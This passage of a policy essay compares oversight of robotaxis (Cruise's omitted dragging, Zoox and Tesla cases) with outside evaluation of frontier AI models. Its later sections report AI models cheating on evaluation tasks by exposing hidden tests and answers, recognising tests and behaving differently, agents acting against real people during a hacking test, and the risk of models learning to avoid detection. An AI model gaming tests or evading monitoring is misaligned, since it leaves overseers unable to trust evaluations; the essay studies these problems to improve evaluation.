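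The terms of the exemption make up for some of this. According to a Reuters report in Carrier Management (2026), Zoox must file extra reports on crashes and inappropriate stops, publish maps of where its vehicles operate, and keep all its remote operators in the United States. It can't sell the vehicles to the public. NHTSA sets the detailed terms in operational authorisations, which it can change as the system develops, and it can revoke the exemption if it finds major safety problems. This gives the agency more control over Zoox than over a company that certifies its own cars, although the announcement mentions no independent assessment of the driving software. Smart Cities Dive reported that Zoox also still needed to meet state requirements before it could charge for rides in California and Nevada.

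The exemption was part of a package that NHTSA announced on July 30. An interim rule lets the agency exempt vehicles that have already been built. Interim guidance describes the information applicants need to supply, which should reduce the long exchanges that slowed earlier applications. NHTSA is also updating its technical guidance on automated vehicles for the first time since 2017, with sections on remote assistance, safety management and emergency responders. The technical guidance can spread good practice, but companies are not required to follow it.

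### A national driving standard

The most ambitious part of the package is a plan for the first federal standard on how well an ADS drives. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* announces a three-year, $5 million consortium called A2SCEND, run with SAE Industry Technologies Consortia, to gather data and bring together experts. NHTSA Administrator Jonathan Morrison expects the first standards by the end of the Trump administration in January 2029. The consortium would run until about mid-2029, so the agency may have to write the standards before the research is finished.

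By law, a federal standard must be practicable and objective, and its test must allow a manufacturer to make sure the vehicle passes. A requirement to drive like a careful human would not qualify, but a requirement to stop for a dummy crossing at a set speed from a set distance might. NHTSA would need to vary the test cases, as Euro NCAP now does, to keep engineers from tuning cars to them.

Even with a federal standard, companies would certify their own results. The standard could also replace stricter state rules on the same aspects of driving, and one of NHTSA's stated aims is to end the "patchwork" of state regulation. A demanding federal test could justify the loss of state authority, but an easy one would reduce California's power with little benefit to the public.

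### Bills in Congress

At the end of July 2026, federal law didn't require developers to submit a safety case. The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, a House bill, would require them to prepare one. How much this would achieve depends on who reads the safety case, because a developer that shows it to no one else is still only certifying itself.

Several other bills would create a federal framework or change the exemption process, according to Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026). The most advanced proposal would create a framework for trucks and other commercial vehicles. A House committee had approved it as part of the BUILD America 250 Act, a bill to renew federal transport programmes due to expire on September 30.

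*Green Lights and Red Flags* (Fischer, 2026) reports that Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy also wrote to Congress on July 22 to ask for mandatory safety management systems, national data sharing and an end to restrictive limits on deployment. He also asked for a voluntary pilot programme, less than a month after NHTSA had abandoned AV STEP for lack of interest. The new programme would override state laws, which would give companies a much better reason to join. If Congress creates the programme, it could make AV STEP's independent assessment a condition of entry.

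### Twenty feet that Cruise left out

On October 2, 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but hit her, then stopped. Its software misclassified the crash as a side impact and started to pull the car over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise staff met officials from NHTSA, the DMV and the mayor's office the next day. More than 100 employees already knew about the dragging, but nobody at Cruise mentioned it in those meetings. Staff played a video of the crash and expected officials to see the dragging for themselves, though a poor internet connection probably kept some from seeing the end. Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging. The DMV learned of it from another government agency and suspended Cruise's driverless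 permits on October 24.

Cruise then hired a law firm, Quinn Emanuel, to investigate what it had told regulators, and an engineering firm, Exponent, to examine the crash. Quinn Emanuel reviewed more than 200,000 documents and interviewed 88 people. It blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators, but didn't find that the company's leaders had set out to deceive them. Exponent traced the software's mistake and concluded that an attentive human would have known that something had happened and would have checked before driving on.

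Cruise contracted these reviews, like the audits of Waymo and Gatik, but they were far more critical, and Cruise published them. By then it had lost its permits and needed to regain officials' trust, and a favourable report would not have convinced them because they already knew what had gone wrong.

In 2024, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over its incomplete reports. Later that year, it admitted in a deal with federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report, and it paid a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business that December.

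Cruise also recalled 950 cars to change how they behaved after a crash. It estimated that without the repair, a similarly dangerous collision might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. A million miles of testing would have had a 1% to 10% chance of producing one, so road tests before launch would probably have missed the fault. A red team might have found it sooner by asking what the car would do with someone trapped underneath.

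Oversight after deployment got this fault repaired, but only after it had injured someone, and regulators got their first account of the crash from the company they were supposed to be checking. Requiring companies to hand over the complete video and vehicle log after any serious crash would make an omission like this much harder.

### Driverless cars at fire scenes

A robotaxi that blocks an ambulance may cause serious harm without hitting anything, so the incident may never appear in federal crash reports. In 2023, San Francisco's fire department recorded dozens of cases of driverless cars getting in its way. On July 8, 2026, NHTSA wrote to developers about "a clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with police and other emergency responders. Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked firefighters, and failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones.

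NHTSA called this a "functional insufficiency" rather than treating these cases as rare and excusable. It told developers to bring solutions to meetings it would schedule by the end of the month, and threatened enforcement against any that failed to act. But the letter named no company and set no standard, so an outsider can't use it to judge whether a particular fleet has improved.

The letter may have had some effect. Carrier Management reports that Zoox later recalled all 105 of its vehicles because they might not detect heavy smoke, particularly during active emergencies, though the company may already have been working on the problem. NHTSA granted Zoox's exemption later in July. The extra reports on inappropriate stops should reveal some incidents that crash reports miss.

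A bill from Representative Kevin Mullin of California would turn the letter's demands into law. As Fischer describes it, companies would have to answer an emergency hotline within 30 seconds and keep their cars out of a closed area within two minutes of being notified. NHTSA would have two years to write minimum performance standards for how the cars support emergency work. Outsiders could easily check compliance with the time limits, since a fire department could call the hotline and time the answer.

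### Tesla certifies a car without pedals

Tesla put its Cybercab, a two-seat robotaxi, into commercial service in Austin on September 3, 2026. The car has no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. Zoox had applied for an exemption for its similar vehicle, but Tesla certified that the Cybercab met every applicable standard.

NHTSA opened an investigation the same day. It covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles and will examine the technical data behind the certification, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). Much may depend on which standards Tesla considered "applicable." If Tesla decided that a rule about a driver's brake pedal can't apply to a car with no driver, it could claim to comply without meeting that rule. NHTSA has proposed changing the brake standard to allow such cars, but Xinhua's *U.S. regulator opens probe into Tesla Cybercab self-certification*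 (2026) reports that the existing standards remain in force until the agency finishes rewriting them.

NHTSA sent Tesla 21 questions and required sworn answers by October 30. Tesla replied, but according to *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026), the public version of its response contains no information. Only NHTSA's investigators can read the full answers, so independent engineers can't check Tesla's reasoning. The agency had not announced a finding by early November.

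NHTSA might resolve this case as it did an earlier one. In 2023 it investigated Zoox for certifying that a vehicle without pedals complied with federal safety standards. It closed that case after granting Zoox a special exemption in August 2025, on the condition that the company remove or cover its statements that the vehicle complied. A similar settlement would be harder for Tesla to accept. A special exemption doesn't allow commercial service, and a general one would normally limit Tesla to 2,500 Cybercabs a year. Zoox's exemption also forbids sales to the public. But Tesla hopes to deliver its first Cybercabs to customers by the end of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Safety Agency Sets Oct. 30 Deadline for Tesla Cybercab Answers* (2026).

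The investigation may settle whether a car without pedals can comply with rules written for drivers. It is unlikely to establish whether the Cybercab drives safely, because no federal standard covers that. The petition about school zones, with its three videos, addresses driving safety more directly.

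## How does this compare with the evaluation of frontier AI models?

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model at or near the limit of current capability, such as the latest versions of Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT. One model can write software, answer medical questions and work alone for hours as an agent. Outsiders test these models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and for misbehaviour, such as deceiving the people in charge of them. These testers depend on the AI companies' goodwill about as much as robotaxi researchers depend on that of robotaxi companies. But they have published some sharp criticism of the AI companies' safety arguments, while no auditor has published similar criticism of a robotaxi's safety case.

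### Who does the testing

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body set up in November 2023, tests models before release. It has found dozens of vulnerabilities, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, but it can't compel a company to hand over a model. In September 2026 the White House asked the leading American companies to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Anthropic declined to submit a model for the second time in a month, according to Kelly (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. AISI got its access back after 17 days. A carmaker can't withhold a vehicle from a type-approval authority in this way, because the vehicle can't be approved without the examination.

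The US government has a testing institute too. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 lists outside biology tests by the institute, under the name CAISI, and by the nonprofit SecureBio. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) mentions work with a "Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence," which appears to be the same US institute under a new name.

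Testing a model can be dangerous. In August 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that AI agents with internet access had taken sustained action against real people during a hacking test. The equivalent in driving would be a test car leaving the track and driving into town. AISI paused its riskiest tests, tightened its controls on internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran. By October it could resume most of its work, according to its report *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

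METR, an American nonprofit, is the most prominent evaluator outside government. It says in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it takes no payment for its evaluations, though it accepts free use of the companies' models. It is in a better position than a hired auditor because it has no fee to lose by being critical, but it still needs a company's permission to see an unreleased model.

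Once a model is on sale, anyone with an account can test it, and anyone with enough computing power can run a model whose developer publishes the weights. METR has evaluated several Chinese models without their developers' involvement. Robotaxi researchers have no equivalent access, because operators don't sell their cars. However, tests done after a model's release come too late to inform the decision to release it.

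Some exercises invite the public. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes one from autumn 2024, run with the US standards institute NIST and open to any adult living in the United States. Its 457 participants tried to make three language models misbehave in everyday roles, for example by getting a meal planner to give harmful advice or a film guide to reveal spoilers. The organisers then chose a smaller team from the 30 highest scorers to attack four companies' office software in person. A third exercise, run with Singapore's government, tested for bias across nine countries and their languages. Large and varied groups are good at finding offensive or culturally ignorant answers that a developer's own staff might miss. They are much less suited to testing whether a model will help someone make a weapon, because that would mean inviting hundreds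 of strangers to try to extract the instructions.

### Ten business days with Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, 2026. Before the release, METR (2026) could use the model for ten business days through an API, the connection software developers use to send it requests.

METR wanted to know whether the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. It ran five tasks, including a constrained version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible and a test of reasoning about conceptual arguments. METR did not assess alignment, meaning whether the model reliably acts as its developers intend, and it did not check whether Anthropic had complied with its own safety thresholds.

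METR drafted a summary, Anthropic had the chance to edit it, and METR approved the final text. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which accompanied the release, concludes that the model was still far from replacing Anthropic's research staff and adds that outside testing supported this conclusion. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names METR and Frontier Design as testers. Nothing in these documents suggests that METR's work delayed or changed the release. A bad result might have done so, but only if Anthropic had chosen to act on it.

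Sometimes the company's own evidence matters more than outside tests. Three weeks earlier, METR (2026) had based its assessment of another model, Claude Mythos 5.1, mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. Type-approval examiners rely on a carmaker's simulations in much the same way.

Deeper access can lead evaluators to less comfortable conclusions. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was getting "employee-like access." The following month, METR agreed with the company in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's July models had posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the early warning threshold for automated research. METR had seen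 a private version of the risk report and extensive internal data, and it could hardly have reached this view by sending requests to a model for ten days.

### What the company may cut

Readers of an outside evaluation need to know what the company could remove from it. AI evaluators now often disclose this, and the terms vary widely.

In the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing but can't check the reasoning.

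When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the text. METR had an informal understanding that they would check only for confidential information, and METR changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion that relied on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. Anthropic had a veto over *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) and made no redactions.

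In November OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other evaluators, including Apollo Research, which will place six people at OpenAI for four months. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Apollo's terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may redact confidential material but can't remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Mowshowitz welcomes the project but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

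| Evaluation | What the evaluator could see | The company's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| METR, Claude Opus 5.5 | The model, for ten business days | Could edit the summary, which METR then approved |
| METR, GPT-5.6 Sol | The model with and without its safeguards, and its raw written reasoning | Had to approve the post |
| Jurkovic and colleagues, risk report | Anthropic's internal report | Could veto or redact; did neither |
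| METR, research acceleration at Anthropic | Extensive internal data | Could redact non-public information; cut most of the key evidence |
| Apollo Research, OpenAI | Selected models, training data and monitoring systems | May redact confidential material, but not for being unfavourable |

All of these arrangements restrict the evaluator in some way, but readers can judge the terms. Waymo's announcement of its TÜV SÜD audits did not include such terms.

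### Who can stop a release?

A company can slow down voluntarily. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing their reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, to improve safety after a wave of incidents in which AI systems acted against their developers' intentions. But a company that slows down voluntarily can also speed up again, and outsiders might never find out.

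European law gives officials more power over frontier models than British or American law. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, test them adversarially and report serious incidents. The European Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine a company that refuses. This resembles the American vehicle recall system more than type approval, because a company can release a model without a certificate.

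The Act doesn't always require an outside evaluator. Companies can demonstrate compliance by signing a Code of Practice, whose signatories agree to use qualified independent evaluators. They may skip this if the model is as safe as one that has already been assessed, or if they search properly and can't find anyone suitable. The second exception could matter a lot because the field has so few experts.

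Signatories must also give the EU's AI Office a safety framework, which describes how the company will identify and limit catastrophic risks. California requires large developers to publish theirs and can fine them up to $1 million for each violation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) points out that it is still unclear what would count as a violation.

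Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI help set requirements for firms that evaluate models used in sensitive areas such as critical infrastructure. The UK's national accreditation service could then certify the firms that meet them.

A compulsory licence would go further and let the government remove a careless or overly friendly evaluator, as a type-approval authority can with a technical service. But much of the best outside work comes from a handful of small organisations, and a badly designed licence could exclude them or commit everyone to immature methods. AV STEP, NHTSA's abandoned proposal, offers a compromise in its rules on assessors' qualifications and conflicts of interest. Anthropic already says that its evaluators shouldn't hold its shares or depend on it financially or operationally. However, operational independence is hard to achieve when the company can withdraw the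 access an evaluator needs.

### The two fields side by side

| | Automated driving | Frontier AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Object tested | A vehicle with its software, sensors and remote staff, within an operational design domain (ODD) | A model, sometimes with its safeguards and the company's monitoring |
| Baseline | Human drivers, though studies disagree about which ones | The time people need for a task, when measuring ability; none agreed for misuse or loss of control |
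| Unit of exposure | Miles | None agreed; candidates include conversations, tasks and hours of agent work |
| Access | Robotaxi operators rarely lend cars; approval authorities can demand them | Anyone can use a released model; companies choose who sees an unreleased one |
| Who pays | Developers, for audits and type approval; insurers, universities and governments, for much of the rest | Governments, for their institutes; METR takes no payment from developers |
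| Legal power to stop deployment | Refusal of type approval; in the United States, recalls and suspension of state permits | The EU can act against a model on the market; the UK institute can't |
| Incident reporting | Compulsory for specified crashes in the United States | Compulsory for some serious incidents in the EU and California; elsewhere largely voluntary |
| Retesting after updates | UN rules require a return to the authority if a change affects the approval; no federal equivalent in the United States | Outsiders test some major releases; no general duty to repeat their tests after smaller updates |

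### Driving has miles

AI evaluation looks less settled than crash research. A common explanation, which is partly right, is that a general model has no natural comparison, whereas a robotaxi does one job in a limited area and people already do the same job over a known number of miles.

Evaluators have built a human baseline for some abilities. METR gives a model more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. METR then estimates the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

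A long time horizon means a more capable model, not a safer one. Testers want a car to pass its track tests, but when they test a model for dangerous abilities, they hope to find a limit, and a model that passes every test doesn't show one. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and would have needed harder ones to put an upper bound on the model's ability. By November the problem had grown, as *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) indicates in its full title, which adds that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure."

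Driving's advantage over frontier AI in evaluation is also smaller than it looks. The human injury-crash rates that Waymo and IIHS use for San Francisco differ more than fivefold, and Waymo's cars had trouble on flooded roads despite their limited operational design domain (ODD).

A general AI model has no equivalent of miles driven, which is a good reason not to expect one safety figure for the whole model. A product that does a specific job should still have figures, because its uses can be counted. If a shop uses a model to answer customers' emails, for example, it can count the replies, check how many falsely promise a refund, and compare that rate with its human staff's.

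### When the model may know it is a test

Carmakers can tune a system to a known test. An AI model may also recognise the test and behave differently, even if no one planned this.

A model's behaviour can badly distort a measurement, as METR found when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it was supposed to pass, and in another it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

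METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Counting it as success raised the estimate to more than 270 hours, far beyond the range the tasks can measure. Excluding the affected attempts gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these figures robust.

METR concluded from other evidence, including benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI, that the model could not fully automate AI research. OpenAI released the model to the public on July 9, about two weeks after METR's report, according to Enterprise DNA's *GPT-5.6 Sol Is Out. What Safety Testing Revealed*.

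A model can cheat without considering whether it is being watched, so cheating alone doesn't prove that it recognises tests. Anthropic gave more direct evidence when it wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 could often distinguish a test from real use even when it didn't mention this (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Claude Opus 4.6*). But models can also guess wrong about tests. Forkast reports that in one of Apollo's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol was completely mistaken in about 70% of the samples where it tried to work out what the evaluators were measuring.

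Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of real situations of a certain kind, but never when it detects a test. If it detects 90% of tests, 1,000 tests will produce about two cases of misbehaviour instead of 20. If it detects 99%, the testers will probably see none. Running more tests of the same kind won't help much, because the rule of three applies only when the tests resemble real use.

Volkswagen's diesel cars also recognised their emissions test, but only because engineers had written the software to do so. A driving system that learns from data could in principle learn to recognise a test track, though none of the driving studies described so far found this. AI models face the tuning problem as well. Cotra warns that it is hard to tell whether training has made models behave better or has just taught them to do well on alignment benchmarks. So the argument holds, except that AI evaluators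 have to deal with both test recognition and tuning instead of swapping one for the other.

The best remedy is to look at behaviour outside the test. OpenAI has agreed to let METR examine records from its largest run of reinforcement learning. These records serve something like the purpose of crash data, but they are harder to interpret. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and shared fairly obvious misbehaviour by GPT-5.6 Sol. It wrote that it could become more worried if future models showed much less of it, because they might have learned to avoid detection. A fall in robotaxi crashes does not raise the same concern, because a crash usually leaves a damaged car and another driver who wants compensation.

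### Disasters that ordinary use won't reveal

Crashes happen often enough for evaluators to count them, and next month's traffic will probably resemble this month's. Catastrophic misuse of an AI model is different because a person chooses when and how to attempt it.

Suppose a company reviews a million randomly chosen conversations and finds none in which its model gave serious help with a weapon. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as three per million, or 3,000 such conversations a week for a service that handles a billion a week. Even this weak limit applies only while people keep using the model in the same way. If someone finds a wording that gets past the safeguards and posts it online, the rate could rise within hours.

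Evaluators of frontier AI models test dangerous abilities and safeguards directly, which is closer to a security red team's method than to a crash study. For Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic decided to assume that the model could help with known chemical and biological weapons but not with new ones, and released it with extra biological safeguards.

Vehicles pose the same problem. Waymo's 271.3 million miles can't be used to estimate how likely a hostile government is to push a malicious update to a fleet, so the EU's experts had to rely on judgement. AI models also cause plenty of accidents that can be counted, such as an agent deleting the wrong files. The argument therefore holds for attacks but not accidents, and each field needs separate methods for the two.

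### What AI evaluation could borrow

Compulsory incident reporting is the most promising practice for AI evaluation to borrow from automated driving. NHTSA's crash reports have prompted investigations and recalls, and IIHS couldn't have done its study without them. Longpre and colleagues note that laws such as the EU's AI Act are beginning to require incident reports for AI, but the existing channels are inconsistent. Among the 12 they compared, one form has seven fields and another has 53. Some accept only security vulnerabilities, and others accept only events that have already happened.

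The main argument against a single compulsory reporting scheme is that people can disagree about whether a strange answer from a chatbot is an incident at all, whereas a crash is a physical event. Another objection is that a company with good monitoring will find more incidents and look worse than a careless competitor. OpenAI might also have shared less with METR if every internal incident had automatically become a public report.

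A narrow rule could avoid much of this. It might start with events that affect someone outside the company, such as an agent getting into another organisation's computers without permission. AISI's August accident would probably have qualified, since the agents acted against real people. As with crashes, the rule should penalise only failure to report.

Incident counts would mean much more if companies also published exposure data, meaning how much their agents are used. Twelve cases of an agent deleting files without permission would be an alarming three per 10,000 if they occurred in 40,000 tasks, but only three per million if they occurred in 4 million. Tasks are less comparable than miles, though. An agent that works for ten hours has far more chances to go wrong than one that works for ten minutes, so a rise in incidents per task might only reflect longer tasks. Hours of agent work,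 listed separately for coding, office work and other uses, would be a better measure. Companies will say that such figures reveal too much to competitors, and they have a point, but Waymo publishes its mileage by city without apparent serious harm to its business. Exposure data would do little to help measure the risk of deliberate catastrophe.

Audited safety cases are the hardest of the three to transfer to frontier AI. Cotra, who works at METR, argues that the companies' claims about loss of control are still too vague to verify. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, so an auditor has no firm standard to check the claims against. Cotra thinks outside investigators should produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible, rather than check claims in a structured document.

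The safety frameworks support Cotra's point about vagueness. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 of them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18% and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. Many of the companies write that they "may consider" an important step such as pausing development, and an auditor can't catch a company breaking a promise like that. A company that matched the best of the 12 on each criterion would still score only 54%. The scores measure written commitments, so a company's actual practice could be better or worse.

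Yet METR has already shown that an outsider can usefully examine an immature argument. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other faults, the report relied on a survey about model use that was too small and too loosely worded to provide much evidence about the overall level of risk. Reviews like this are worth having now, but a certificate declaring a model safe would be premature because it would suggest that open questions had been settled.

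### What vehicle testing could borrow

A robotaxi company could go well beyond TÜV SÜD's audits at Waymo by inviting in an outside team on terms like Apollo's. Over four months, six people could write their own scenarios for the company's simulator, read the remote-assistance logs and try to find failures its engineers had missed. They could then publish their methods and findings, with a description of anything the company had cut.

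This approach calls for caution. Deep access requires trust, and evaluators who spend months alongside a company's engineers may start to adopt their views. A company might also redact so much that the public gets a conclusion without the evidence, as largely happened with METR's assessment of Anthropic. The approach is also new, even in AI. Apollo has not yet published its reports on OpenAI, so nobody knows how well its terms will work in practice.

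Public red teaming could not safely take place on public roads, because inviting 457 people to confuse real robotaxis would endanger everyone nearby. A company could connect its planning software to an online simulator and let cyclists, truck drivers and firefighters build difficult scenes. They might anticipate problems like the San Francisco prank of fifty simultaneous bookings. The results could not be used to estimate a crash rate, because nobody knows how often the invented scenes occur in real life, and contestants competing for a prize would probably invent some absurd ones. The exercise would also not test perception unless the company simulated the sensors too.

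Flaw reporting looks easier to adopt. Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI, an open-source system that lets someone send one form to several developers, security bodies and incident databases. A version for vehicles could send a fire captain's complaint about a blocked fire engine to the operator, NHTSA and the state at the same time.

NHTSA already accepts complaints from the public, so a new form might only add more of them. Some reports would be mistaken, and people who dislike robotaxis might invent a few. Longpre and colleagues also found that people who report flaws want a short form, while those who receive the reports want detail. FLARE-AI deals with this by requiring only six fields and showing further questions when they are relevant. The problem is easier to solve for robotaxis because they record their own trips. A witness would need to give little more than the time, the place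 and what went wrong, and the operator could check the report against the car's log. A regulator should be able to ask for the same log, since otherwise only the operator could judge whether the witness was right.
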